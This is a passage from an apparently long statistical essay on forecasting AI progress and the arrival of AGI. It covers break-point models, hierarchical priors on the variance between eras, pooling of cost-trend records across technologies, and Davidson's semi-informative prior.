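| Last five years of data only | 2.00 |
| Old data discounted by 5% a month | 2.04 |
| All data, no breaks | 2.06 |

Allowing for new breaks cut the error by about 13% compared with assuming that the last regime would continue. In the version published in 2006, Pesaran and colleagues again report that their forecasts beat those from a range of alternatives. *Predictability and Breaks* (Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) extended the approach to US stock returns and to the decisions of investors who expect further breaks.

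The Treasury bill result is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. All sixty forecasts share one starting point and follow a single path of interest rates, so together they are close to a single test. The rate also fell sharply after 2000, which was probably a break, so the test favoured a model that expects breaks.

The forecast ranges show this more clearly. The actual rate should fall outside a model's central 90% range about one month in ten. In 2001 and 2002, it did so in 16 of 24 months for the model that assumed the last regime would continue, and in none for the model that allowed new breaks. In the previous three years, though, it did so in 5 of 36 months for the first model and 11 for the second, so allowing for a break made the ranges less reliable before the break happened.

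Pesaran and colleagues attribute the method's success to shrinkage towards a common distribution whose parameters the data estimate "reasonably precisely". Their own estimates cast doubt on this. The coefficient on the previous month's rate ranged from 0.89 to 1.005 across the seven regimes, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The common distribution they estimated for it had a standard deviation of about 0.44, which suggests that most of its spread came from the prior. They also found that a prior favouring a small spread pulled all the regimes towards the common mean, though the results were stable once the prior allowed enough variation.

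Nearly half of the coefficients drawn from such a wide distribution would exceed one, which means that interest rates would grow without limit. Pesaran and colleagues therefore ran a second version that ruled out such values, but this hardly changed the error.

The chance that the regime in force in 1997 would last the full sixty months is also uncertain. Their formula puts it at roughly 50%, using the average values they report for the parameters of the prior on p and a regime about a hundred months old. As the previous section noted, the formula counts an exit for this regime even though it hasn't ended. Without that exit, the chance is about 73%.

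### How the old eras return

For the current era alone, the slow decades lose their influence as soon as τ is large compared with the standard error. They regain it when the forecaster allows the era to end. Suppose τ is 1 in the three-era example, the recent era has a 90% chance of continuing each year, and any later era draws its own rate from the common distribution. The expected rate k years ahead is then

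0.9^k × 3.61 + (1 − 0.9^k) × 2.05.

The expected rate ten years ahead is 2.6 points a year. The recent era's data have a weight of 86% in the estimate of today's rate, 50% in the expected rate in ten years, and about 30% in the expected rate in the distant future. The expected gain reaches 40 points after 14 years, compared with 11 years if the recent era never ends.

Choosing a larger τ doesn't prevent this. At τ = 3, the estimated current rate is 3.95, almost exactly the rate in the recent data, but the estimate of μ rises only to 2.12. As τ grows, this estimate approaches the simple average of the three eras, in which the two slow eras have two thirds of the weight. At τ = 3, the expected gain takes 13 years to reach the goal, compared with 10 if the current era never ends. A forecaster can be nearly certain that AI is now progressing at 4 points a year and still expect about half that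 rate after the next break.

A large τ makes the next era's rate more uncertain. At τ = 1, the rate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points and a 10% chance of exceeding the current rate, which a two-state switching model rules out. At τ = 3, the chance of a faster era is 30%, but there is also a 27% chance that the rate is negative. Capabilities rarely shrink for years at a time, so a forecaster who needs a large τ should restrict the rates to positive values or model their logarithms, much as Pesaran and colleagues restricted their coefficients.

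The number of eras matters too, and the forecaster often chooses it. The next table uses the same old data, with an average rate of 1.2 points a year, but divides them into one, two or four equally informative eras. It assumes τ = 1.

| Old eras | Estimated current rate | Expected rate in the next era |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Two | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Four | 3.5 | 1.7 |

A forecaster who divides a long slow period into four eras expects much slower progress after the next break than one who treats it as a single era, because each extra era is another slow draw from the common distribution. The division hardly changes the estimate of the current rate. Chib's method estimates the break dates, which leaves less of this choice to the forecaster, but the division still depends on the priors for the breaks.

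### Whether eras are exchangeable

Drawing every era's rate from a common distribution treats the eras as exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their labels wouldn't change the forecaster's beliefs about their rates. To check this, a forecaster can imagine learning that three eras had rates of 1.0, 1.4 and 4.0, but not which era had which rate. A forecaster who thinks the 4.0 most likely came last doesn't regard the eras as exchangeable.

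The assumption suits interest rates, which rise and fall without an obvious long-run direction. Bauwens and colleagues describe it as sensible where breaks recur, and note that it implies a regime in the 2000s is as likely to resemble one from the 1950s as a more recent one. This is much harder to accept for AI research, where a later era inherits the methods of earlier ones and has usually had more researchers and computing power. If later eras are therefore systematically faster, the average pace of all past eras is too low a forecast for the next one.

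However, the next era could be slower even if every previous one was faster than the last, because easy gains may run out and spending on computing power can't outgrow the economy forever. Three eras are too few to settle whether the rates follow a trend, since even if the eras are exchangeable, their true rates have a one in six chance of coming in rising order.

Koop and Potter (2004), in *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models*, use a prior that does not treat regimes as exchangeable. A new regime's parameters depend partly on the previous regime's parameters, partly on the history of earlier breaks, and partly on chance. In the simplest model of this kind, each era's rate equals the previous era's rate plus a random step. Older eras then influence the next one only through the current rate, and the forecast has the same centre before and after a break.

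Bauwens and colleagues compared the exchangeable prior of Pesaran and colleagues with a version of the Koop and Potter prior on 60 US economic series. Among the 39 quarterly series, the exchangeable prior gave the smallest errors of any method for eight series one quarter ahead and three series a year ahead. The Koop and Potter version did so for three series one quarter ahead and five a year ahead. Other models had the smallest errors for most series, and the average differences between the two priors were not statistically significant. No quarterly series had more than three breaks, and Bauwens and colleagues note that the two priors give nearly the same results when breaks are few and the estimated spread between regimes is large. The comparison is therefore little help in choosing between them for AI, which has just as few eras.

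A forecaster can keep the hierarchical model and answer the objection by putting a trend in μ. The mean for era j becomes

μ_j = α + γ × j,

where γ is the average increase from one era to the next. The eras are then exchangeable only in their deviations from the trend, so the 4.0 no longer has to count as an unusually lucky draw. The table compares this with the other priors on the three invented eras. It uses τ = 1 and, for the prior centred on the previous era, random steps with a standard deviation of one point.

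| Belief about the eras | Estimated current rate | Expected rate in the next era | Chance the next era is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable | 3.6 | 2.1 | 10% |
| Centred on the previous era | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50% |
| Trend, with no prior opinion about γ | 3.9 | 5.1 | 73% |
| Trend, with γ probably within half a point of zero | 3.7 | 3.0 | 30% |

All four rows give nearly the same estimate for the present, but their expected rates for the next era range from 2.1 to 5.1. The 5.1 has a standard deviation of about two points. It comes from extending a line through the rates of three eras, two of which are almost equal, so a single fast era determines most of the slope. The last row uses a sceptical prior on the trend, with γ normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and three eras are too little data to outweigh it.

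The forecaster also has to choose whether the trend runs over era number, calendar years or computing power. A trend in era number assumes that the increase from one era to the next doesn't depend on how long the eras lasted. A trend in calendar years would allow for a larger increase over a long, slow era. A trend in computing power would explain the faster rates by their cause, but the forecaster would then have to predict how much computing power the next era will have. If growth in computing power stalled, the model could forecast a slower era even with a positive γ.

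## Estimating the variance between eras from very few eras

A hierarchical prior's forecasts depend on the between-era standard deviation, τ. The example with three invented eras used several values of τ, mostly 1 and 3 points a year, with no reason to prefer any of them. In principle, a forecaster can estimate τ from how much the eras' rates differ, but an estimate from two, three or four eras is very imprecise.

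### What three eras reveal about τ

The forecaster can score each value of τ by how probable it makes the observed rates. Since μ is also unknown, the score averages over all values of μ, treating them as equally likely beforehand. Let u_j = 1/(s_j² + τ²) for era j, and let m be the average of the eras' rates weighted by u_j. For three eras the score, called the marginal likelihood of τ, is

L(τ) ∝ √[u₁u₂u₃/(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)] × exp(−½ Σ u_j (y_j − m)²).

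The exponential penalises a small τ, because rates this different would then be unlikely. The square root penalises a large τ, because a large τ spreads probability over many rates that did not occur. The table applies the formula to the earlier rates of 1.0 and 1.4 (standard error 0.3 each) and 4.0 (standard error 0.5), omitting a constant that does not depend on τ.

| τ | Marginal likelihood | Share of the highest value |
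|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000005 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.055 | 67% |
| 1.55 | 0.082 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 7% |

The recent rate is so far from the old ones that τ can't be near zero. Above that, the eras provide little evidence about its value. A forecaster who began with even odds on τ = 1 and τ = 3 would end with 54% on 1 and 46% on 3. Every value from about 0.6 to 8 has at least a tenth of the highest likelihood.

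The data weakly limit how large τ can be because, with k eras, the likelihood at large τ falls only in proportion to 1/τ^(k − 1). Doubling a large τ therefore halves the likelihood with two eras, and cuts it to a quarter with three and an eighth with four. If the forecaster merges the two old eras into one with a rate of 1.2, the likelihood peaks at τ = 1.9, but at τ = 10 it is still about a third of its peak.

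The lower end is loose when the eras happen to look alike. Most research on this problem comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, usually clinical trials. There, τ measures how much a treatment's true effect varies from one trial to another. For two trials, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, give the standard estimate as

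τ² = [(y₁ − y₂)² − s₁² − s₂²]/2,

with negative values set to zero. Suppose a forecaster had made this calculation before the recent era began, with only the rates of 1.0 and 1.4. The result is (0.16 − 0.18)/2, which is negative, so the estimate of τ is zero. That forecaster would have expected the next era to run at 1.2 points a year, give or take 0.2. It ran at 4.0.

This failure is common. Friede and colleagues simulated pairs of trials with a true τ of 1, which they class as large for their effect measure, and the estimate was zero in 29% of runs with 25 patients per trial and in 8% with 400. It was also zero in four of their five real examples.

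### Where the uncertainty matters

The value of τ often has little effect on the estimate of the current rate. The next table compares two values of τ that fit the three eras almost equally well.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated current rate | 3.6 | 3.95 |
| Expected rate in the next era | 2.05 | 2.1 |
| Standard deviation of the next era's rate | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 90% range for the next era's rate | 0.1 to 4.0 | −3.6 to 7.8 |

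The expected rates after a break are also nearly equal, but the spread around them roughly triples. Suppose a new era began now and lasted. There is a one in ten chance that it would reach the goal of 40 points within 11 years if τ is 1, and within 6 years if τ is 3. At the slow end, the two columns differ between a goal many decades away and one that a falling series never reaches. (The earlier remedy of modelling the logarithms of rates removes the negative values, but the spread would still depend on τ.)

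The estimate of the current rate becomes sensitive to τ when the recent era is short or noisy. If the standard error of the 4.0 were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be 2.3 at τ = 1, which puts the goal 17 years away, and 3.6 at τ = 3, which puts it 11 years away. A forecaster with two years of data from a new benchmark may well be in this position.

### Priors for τ

A Bayesian forecaster gives τ its own prior. The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many groups, but it matters a lot when there are only three, and even some priors that look neutral can then influence the estimate.

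Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, tested several priors for τ on data from eight schools that had run coaching programmes for a college admissions test. A uniform prior on τ worked well there. When he kept only the first three schools, the posterior had a long tail of implausibly large values. With one or two groups the uniform prior fails, because the likelihood falls so slowly as τ grows that the area under its curve is infinite. This in effect sets τ to infinity, so the model does no pooling, whatever the data are.

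For three schools, Gelman used a half-Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/[1 + (τ/A)²]. This density is nearly flat for values of τ well below the scale A and declines gently above it. Setting A at 25 test points, a little higher than he expected τ to be, removed most of the implausible tail. A half-normal prior, with density proportional to exp[−τ²/(2A²)], falls much faster and nearly rules out values beyond two or three times A.

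Analysts often used an inverse-gamma prior for τ² with both parameters set to a tiny value such as 0.001. It is convenient for computation and was meant to carry almost no information. The implied prior on τ behaves much like 1/τ, with a sharp peak close to zero.

The table shows what each prior does with the three invented eras. The scales of 1 and 2 points a year are illustrations.

| Prior | Median of τ | Value that τ has a 5% chance of exceeding | Estimated current rate | Chance the next era is faster than this one |
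|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on τ | 3.3 | 36 | 3.9 | 31% |
| Inverse-gamma, parameters 0.001 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 21% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 21% |
| Half-normal, scale 2 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 19% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 14% |

The uniform prior leaves an 18% chance that eras differ by more than ten points a year, although none has yet exceeded four. The half-normal priors give sensible upper limits, but those limits come mostly from the forecaster's choice of prior. Before any data, the 95th percentile of the half-normal with scale 1 is 2.0, and the three eras move it only to 2.2. They have more effect on the half-Cauchy, lowering its 95th percentile from 25 to 5.

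The inverse-gamma prior looks harmless here only because the recent era is so different from the others. If the recent era's rate were 2.0 instead of 4.0, the three eras would be compatible with a τ of zero. The probability that τ is below 0.1 would then be 29% with prior parameters of 0.001 and 58% with parameters of 0.00001, so a choice between values meant to be too small to matter doubles the probability that the eras are pooled almost completely. Gelman advised against this prior for that reason, and Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, report that statisticians now generally discourage it.

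There is less agreement on what to use instead. Gelman recommended the uniform prior for five groups or more and the half-Cauchy as a starting point for fewer. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) supports the half-Cauchy as a default. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favoured a half-normal with a scale of one. That advice assumes the analyst has scaled the quantities so that one is a natural size. A forecaster who switched from points a year to points a month but kept the same prior would get a different answer.

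Röver and colleagues suggest that, within reason, overestimating τ is less harmful than underestimating it, because a larger τ means less pooling and wider intervals. This is good advice for drug trials, where the danger is unjustified confidence. In arrival forecasts, a larger τ also widens the range after a break, but it lets the recent fast era dominate the estimate of the current rate, so a wide prior on τ chosen out of caution brings the forecast arrival date forward.

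### How often the intervals are right

Statisticians test these methods by simulating many sets of groups with a known τ and computing a 95% interval from each set. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the coverage, and it should be 95%.

In *Random effects meta-analysis*, Partlett and Riley (2016) simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each setting. The conventional interval for μ, which treats the estimated τ as the true one, covered μ too rarely when there were few groups. When the true effects varied much more than the sampling noise and all the studies were the same size, its coverage was 82% with three studies, 88% with five, 92% with ten and 95% with a hundred. With three studies of very unequal size, coverage dropped to 74%. Eras of AI research are also unequal, since the recent one is short.

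Their results for prediction intervals are closer to a forecaster's problem. A prediction interval gives a range for the true effect in a new study, and a forecaster wants a range for the rate in a new era. With three studies in the same setting, the usual formula covered the new effect 99.6% of the time, because it multiplies the standard deviation by 12.7 instead of 1.96 to allow for having so few studies. Applied to the three invented eras, with τ at its best estimate of 1.55, it gives a range for the next era's rate of −21 to 25 points a year, which is correct but too wide to be useful. With more studies, the multiplier shrinks and the coverage can fall short of 95%. When the true effects varied about as much as the noise, coverage was 93% with five studies and 88% with ten. Partlett and Riley found no adjustment that fixed this consistently, and advised caution with such intervals.

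Bayesian intervals are often a reasonable compromise. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016) simulated sets of three small trials, modelled on a review of drugs for children with liver transplants, with a true τ of 0.75. The table gives the results for the average effect.

| Method | Coverage of 95% interval | Average length of interval |
|---|---|---|
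| Conventional, τ treated as known | 92% | 2.5 |
| Conventional, widened for few studies | 99.9% | 5.6 |
| Bayesian, τ uniform from 0 to 4 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Bayesian, half-normal with scale 1 | 98% | 3.0 |
| Bayesian, half-normal with scale 0.5 | 94% | 2.4 |

The short intervals that make the last row look best come from a prior that happened to suit the true τ. In the real transplant data, which also had three trials, the upper end of the 95% interval for τ was 3.4, 1.7 or 0.9, depending on which of the table's three priors was used.

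Other simulations tested priors that matched the truth less well. In *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025), intervals were too wide when the prior implied more variation than there was and too narrow when it implied less. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse-event meta-analysis* reports the same for a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. It also finds that with fewer than four trials, coverage under the inverse-gamma prior with tiny parameters was further from 95% than under two of its alternatives. Seide, Röver and Friede (2019) simulated sets of two, three, five and ten trials in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*. In extreme scenarios, coverage fell as low as 40% for both Bayesian and conventional methods, but the Bayesian intervals did better in most other scenarios.

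Röver and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over the prior, rather than for each value of τ. A 90% range for the next era of AI research is therefore trustworthy only if the prior for τ is roughly right for AI, which simulations of clinical trials can't establish.

A prior on τ also leaves the shape of the common distribution untested. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* notes that the Bayesian approach allows for uncertainty about the average and the spread but not about this shape, which is hard to justify from data when there are few studies. If most eras are slow and a rare one is very fast, which three eras are too few to show, a normal distribution with the right τ will still understate the chance of an extreme era.

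### Options for a forecaster

The simplest response is to give the forecast for several values of τ, say 1, 3 and 8, all of which are consistent with the data from the three eras. Readers can then see that the current rate is fairly well determined but the rate after a break is not. The drawback is that anyone who needs a single distribution must still weight the values of τ, which amounts to choosing a prior.

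Another option is to base the prior for τ on other data. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) does this for gene regulation. Few studies have measured any one link between a genetic variant and a protein that controls genes, so the paper uses many similar links that several studies have measured. A forecaster might use the history of other technologies in the same way.

Borrowing of this kind needs a common scale, because a τ in benchmark points means nothing for solar panels, and logarithms of rates provide one. The three invented rates have a standard deviation of about 0.7 in natural logarithms, before any correction for noise, so a typical era differs from the centre by a factor of about two. Seide and colleagues note that on a log scale, a τ of 1 spreads the central 95% of true values over a factor of fifty. A forecaster may find it easier to judge whether eras of AI progress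 could differ fiftyfold than to judge τ directly.

Cutting the record into more eras can also exaggerate the evidence for a smaller τ. Suppose the forecaster halves each of the two old eras and finds rates of 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, each with a standard error of 0.42. The data and their averages are the same, but the five eras together are now six times as probable at τ = 1 as at τ = 3, compared with 1.2 times before.

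Splitting slow eras in half adds little information about τ, the spread in rates between eras. If an era is a stretch with a constant rate, its two halves share that rate, so splitting it counts the same era twice. Choosing the cuts after seeing the record also lets the forecaster influence the estimate, since cutting wherever the rate happened to jump would produce a larger τ. The forecaster can avoid this by fixing the boundaries for reasons unrelated to the measured rates, such as a change in the dominant method of AI research, and accepting that this leaves very few eras.

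## Pooling rates of progress across technologies

Three eras of AI research are too few to estimate well how much rates of progress vary, but there are dozens of records for other technologies. A forecaster can treat AI as one draw from a population of technologies and use the others to estimate which rates are common and how often a rate changes. The same approach works for evidence that a technology has not arrived yet, where the forecaster uses a population of ambitious projects and looks at how long they took.

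### Cost records for 62 technologies

Most of the data are costs, because almost everything people make has a unit cost. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) covers yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of records for each.

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compares six formulas for how costs fall. Under the generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which an engineer proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The paper tests the formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each one only to data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

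Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law came close behind. One formula combined the two and fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was dropped. For the other five formulas, the square root of the forecast error, with the error measured in powers of ten, started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead. A typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

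With 62 technologies and five formulas, fitting a separate error line to each pair would take 620 parameters. They used 16, by pooling partially:

expected root error = (a_f + a_d) + (b_f + b_d) × years ahead.

The terms a_f and b_f are specific to the formula, and a_d and b_d are a technology's own deviations, drawn from a common normal distribution. The model was fitted to 37,745 hindcast errors. Technologies differed far more than formulas did. With an average starting error, forecasts for the technology with the flattest slope would typically be off by a factor of 1.25 after twenty years, and forecasts for the one with the steepest slope by a factor of nearly nine.

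Nagy and colleagues justify pooling by assuming that costs follow the same kind of process for every technology, so that they can treat any technology as "drawn from an ensemble". But they pool only the forecast errors and estimate each technology's rate of progress from its own data.

### A random walk with shared noise

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gave the errors a formula. They modelled the natural logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

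y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the noise n_t has standard deviation K. A shock to the cost is permanent, so errors accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks h years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² × (h + h²/m).

The first term is future noise and the second is the error in the estimated drift. With five years of data and a ten-year horizon, they are 10 and 20, so two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the drift. With twenty years of data and the same horizon, the second term falls to 5.

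Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 hindcasts up to twenty years ahead, each using only the previous five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. To account for the larger errors, they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. Individual records were too short to estimate the carry-over, so they chose a single value, 0.63, to match the pooled errors.

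For solar panels, the pooled value widens the forecast range without moving its centre. The price had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years. Farmer and Lafond forecast that this would continue, with a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the carry-over, the same formula gives a chance of about 1%.

The model has no change-points. Farmer and Lafond say their data contain several clear breaks in trend, but that these are too small and rare to make forecasting impossible. Their forecast errors support this, since frequent lasting changes in the drift would have made the errors grow faster with the horizon. This is some evidence against expecting a new regime every few years, but weaker evidence about a field with a seventy-year history, because many of the records have only 15 or 20 points. Farmer and Lafond also cite studies in which progress in computing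 accelerated over longer spans, so a constant rate may be a fair approximation only for fifty years or less.

### How much the rates differ

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise for Wright's law on 51 technologies. The forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know, yet Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly. When cumulative production grows at a steady percentage, as it usually does, the two laws give the same forecast, so the tests can't show whether time or production drives progress. The three studies are also not independent confirmations, since all of them rely mainly on one database from the Santa Fe Institute.

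Lafond and colleagues also list the drift of each of their 51 technologies. The median technology's cost fell by about 7% a year. Forty-seven fell by between 1% and 11% a year, and the other four (laser diodes, memory chips, transistors and hard disks) fell by between 25% and 45%. On a log scale the rates have a standard deviation of about 0.8, before any correction for noise, so a typical technology differs from the centre by a factor of about 2.2.

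This spread can serve as the between-group standard deviation in the shrinkage formula of the hierarchical prior. Suppose a new technology's cost has fallen by 22% a year for four years. Farmer and Lafond found that K rises with the rate of improvement, roughly as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift. With that K and their carry-over, four years of data give the logarithm of the rate a standard error of about 0.54. The formula then gives the technology's own record 68% of the weight, and the estimated fall is 15% a year. At that rate, a tenfold drop in cost would take 14 years, compared with 9 years at 22%.

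The weight on the technology's own data rises to 83% after ten years of data and 91% after twenty, so pooling with other technologies lowers the estimate of a fast trend mostly when there are few years of data.

### Adoption of new products

In marketing, Lenk and Rao (1990) used hierarchical Bayes to forecast how quickly buyers adopt a new product. Such a model partially pools the adoption curves of many products. Before launch, the forecast comes entirely from earlier products, and as sales figures arrive it gives more weight to the new product's own sales.

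Work on adoption is closer to the problem of arrival than the cost studies are, since it pools the parameters of a process in time and can forecast before there are any data on a new product. But an adoption record begins only once the product exists. Such records could inform a forecast of how fast AGI would spread, but not of when anyone will build it.

### Projects as a population

The beta distribution in Davidson's semi-informative prior does apply to arrival, and a forecaster can read it as a population. Each project has its own fixed hazard, and AGI is a draw from among them. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the average hazard in the population. The number of virtual successes, v, measures how alike the projects are, because the variance of their hazards is

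(1/N) × (1 − 1/N)/(vN + 1).

When N is large, the standard deviation of the hazard across projects is about 1/√v times the mean. With v = 10, a project at the 90th percentile has only 2.3 times the hazard of one at the 10th. The ratio is 22 with v = 1 and about 170 with v = 0.5. Failures lower the estimated hazard faster when v is small, because projects then vary so much that a long run of failures suggests a hard project.

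Likewise, Davidson would raise v if AGI clearly belonged to one class of similarly difficult projects, and lower it if several unlike classes seemed relevant. Mixing unlike classes lowers the effective v automatically. For example, an equal mixture of two classes, with average hazards of 1/100 and 1/1000 and v = 1 in each, has the same mean and variance as a single population with v of about 0.43. This is slightly below his preferred range of 0.5 to 1.

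If hazards varied as much on a log scale as the 51 rates of progress in the cost data, v would be roughly 2, though difficulty may not vary as much as speed. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036, as forecast from the end of 2020, is 4.7% for v = 2 and 4.2% for v = 1. Raising v from 0.1 to 10 increases it only from 1.6% to 5.1%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the same change increases it from 2.0% to 14%.

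Much of the remaining effect disappears if the forecaster holds the chance of success over a century fixed. A 50% chance in the first hundred years requires a first-trial probability of 1/100 with v = 1, or close to 1/50 with v = 0.5. The forecasts for 2036 are then 8.9% and about 8.0%, respectively.

### Davidson's reference classes

The mean matters more than the spread, and Davidson took it from four reference classes.

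| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 conservatively, 1/50 optimistically | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
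| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class he listed 11 successful research efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. The second is a check on the method. If ten fields are each trying to build something transformative, a high first-trial probability for all of them would predict many breakthroughs, but he expected fewer than 0.5 in ten years. The third assumes that history contains two transformations on the scale of AGI and that the chance of another is proportional to the pace of technological progress. The fourth uses a survey in which the research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year.

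The classes that resemble AGI lack good data. The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem resembles building AGI. He did not use a formula to combine the four classes, and he leaned towards the upper end of his range of 1/1000 to 1/100.

Davidson's list of 11 contains only successes, so its median is too short for the class as a whole. With v = 1, a median of 75 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. If for every success there were one comparable field that had not reached its goal after 75 years, only a quarter of the combined group would have finished by then, and the first-trial probability would be 1/226. With two such fields for every success, it would be 1/376. His choice of 1/300, made partly to correct for this bias, corresponds to about three such fields for every two successes. That ratio is plausible, but nobody has counted these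 fields. Counting abandoned and unfinished research programmes would do more to settle the first-trial probability than any refinement of the model.

### Pooling AI benchmarks with one another

A different kind of pooling stays within AI. Benchmarks saturate within months or years, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They fitted

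score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b sets how sharply scores rise. The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that took both tests. The fitting also penalises large parameter values slightly, which has much the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero.

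On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The scale also predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, and under the fitted conversion a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in time horizon.

The method yields a longer and less noisy progress indicator, which helps with every model in the earlier sections. But all the scores come from AI systems, so they can't be used to estimate how rates vary across technologies or how long fast eras last elsewhere. Neither Farmer and Lafond nor Lafond and colleagues include an AI series. Davidson's reference classes do put AGI alongside other projects, but he combined the classes by judgement.

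### Whether AI belongs in the population

Pooling AI with the cost records of other technologies requires a common unit, and there is none. A 7.6-fold yearly increase in time horizon is a log rate of about 2.0, which is more than three times that of the fastest of the 51 technologies and over four standard deviations above their centre. This gap is better read as a sign that doubling the length of a task and halving the cost of a transistor are different achievements than as a freak event or a measurement error to be shrunk toward the centre. Working in logarithms removes the unit of measurement but not this difference. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of performance, but even that would leave out the tasks that no earlier system could do at any price. Farmer and Lafond face a milder version of the problem, since their data recorded only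 the cost of televisions, which also improved greatly in quality.

The records are also a selected sample. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data come from published experience curves and do not represent all technologies. Chemicals from a single 1972 source make up a large part of the data. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. Restoring those 13 changes the median yearly fall in cost only from about 7% to 6%. Leaving out technologies that failed before anyone kept a cost series creates a larger gap, but its size can't be measured from these data.

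It is also unclear which technologies AI resembles. One remedy is to give each class of technology its own mean. The next table uses the earlier example of a technology whose cost fell by 22% a year for four years, assuming that each population's centre and spread are known.

| Population | Typical yearly fall in cost | Weight on the technology's own record | Estimated yearly fall | Years to a tenfold fall |
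|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 22% | 9 |
| All 51 technologies | 6% | 68% | 15% | 14 |
| The 47 slower ones | 5% | 53% | 12% | 19 |
| The four fast ones | 36% | 23% | 32% | 6 |

Here, the choice of reference class affects the estimate more than the data do. Pooling with the four fast technologies gives a faster estimated rate than the technology's own record does, so pooling is not always the cautious choice. Because those four have similar rates, their average strongly influences the estimate even though the group is small.

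A forecaster who does not know a technology's class can estimate it from the data. Four of the 51 technologies are fast, so the prior probability of the fast class is 8%. Four years of progress at 22% a year raise it to 30%, and the forecast then has two peaks, at about 6 and 19 years. Using two classes gives the distribution of rates a heavier tail. A forecaster can also do this by replacing the normal distribution with one that makes extreme values more probable, so that the estimate for a technology far from the average is pulled less towards it. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in the yearly shocks within a technology, but a single normal curve fits the spread of rates between technologies poorly because of the four fast ones.

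A pooled model can also include covariates, so that the expected rate depends on measurable features of each technology. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes estimated improvement rates for 28 technological domains and a model that predicts a domain's rate. It applies the model to hybrid corn and compares the prediction with the observed rate. Growth in cumulative production is an obvious candidate for a covariate in the data of Lafond and colleagues, where the four fast technologies are the only ones whose log production grew by more than 0.5 a year. A forecaster could use growth in computing power in the same way and expect AI to belong with the fast technologies. However, Lafond and colleagues point out that the causation may run the other way, because a falling price raises demand and therefore production.

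None of these remedies helps if AI differs from every technology in the sample. For example, Ho and colleagues mention the hypothesis that automating AI research would make AI progress accelerate rapidly. Estimating a covariate for this effect would require data on other technologies that did much of their own research and development, and the cost records contain none. Davidson raised the related doubt that AGI may be unusually ambitious even among the ambitious projects in his most relevant reference class. In the population model, that would mean a hazard below the average. A smaller v allows more for this possibility, and equally more for a project that turns out to be unusually easy.

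## Piecewise hazards and survival models of arrival

Records of other technologies can suggest how hard AGI looked when research began, but not whether its hazard has risen since. A forecaster who thinks it has risen can use a model with one hazard for the slow decades and a higher one for recent years. Such models come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown.

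### Survival, cumulative hazard and censoring

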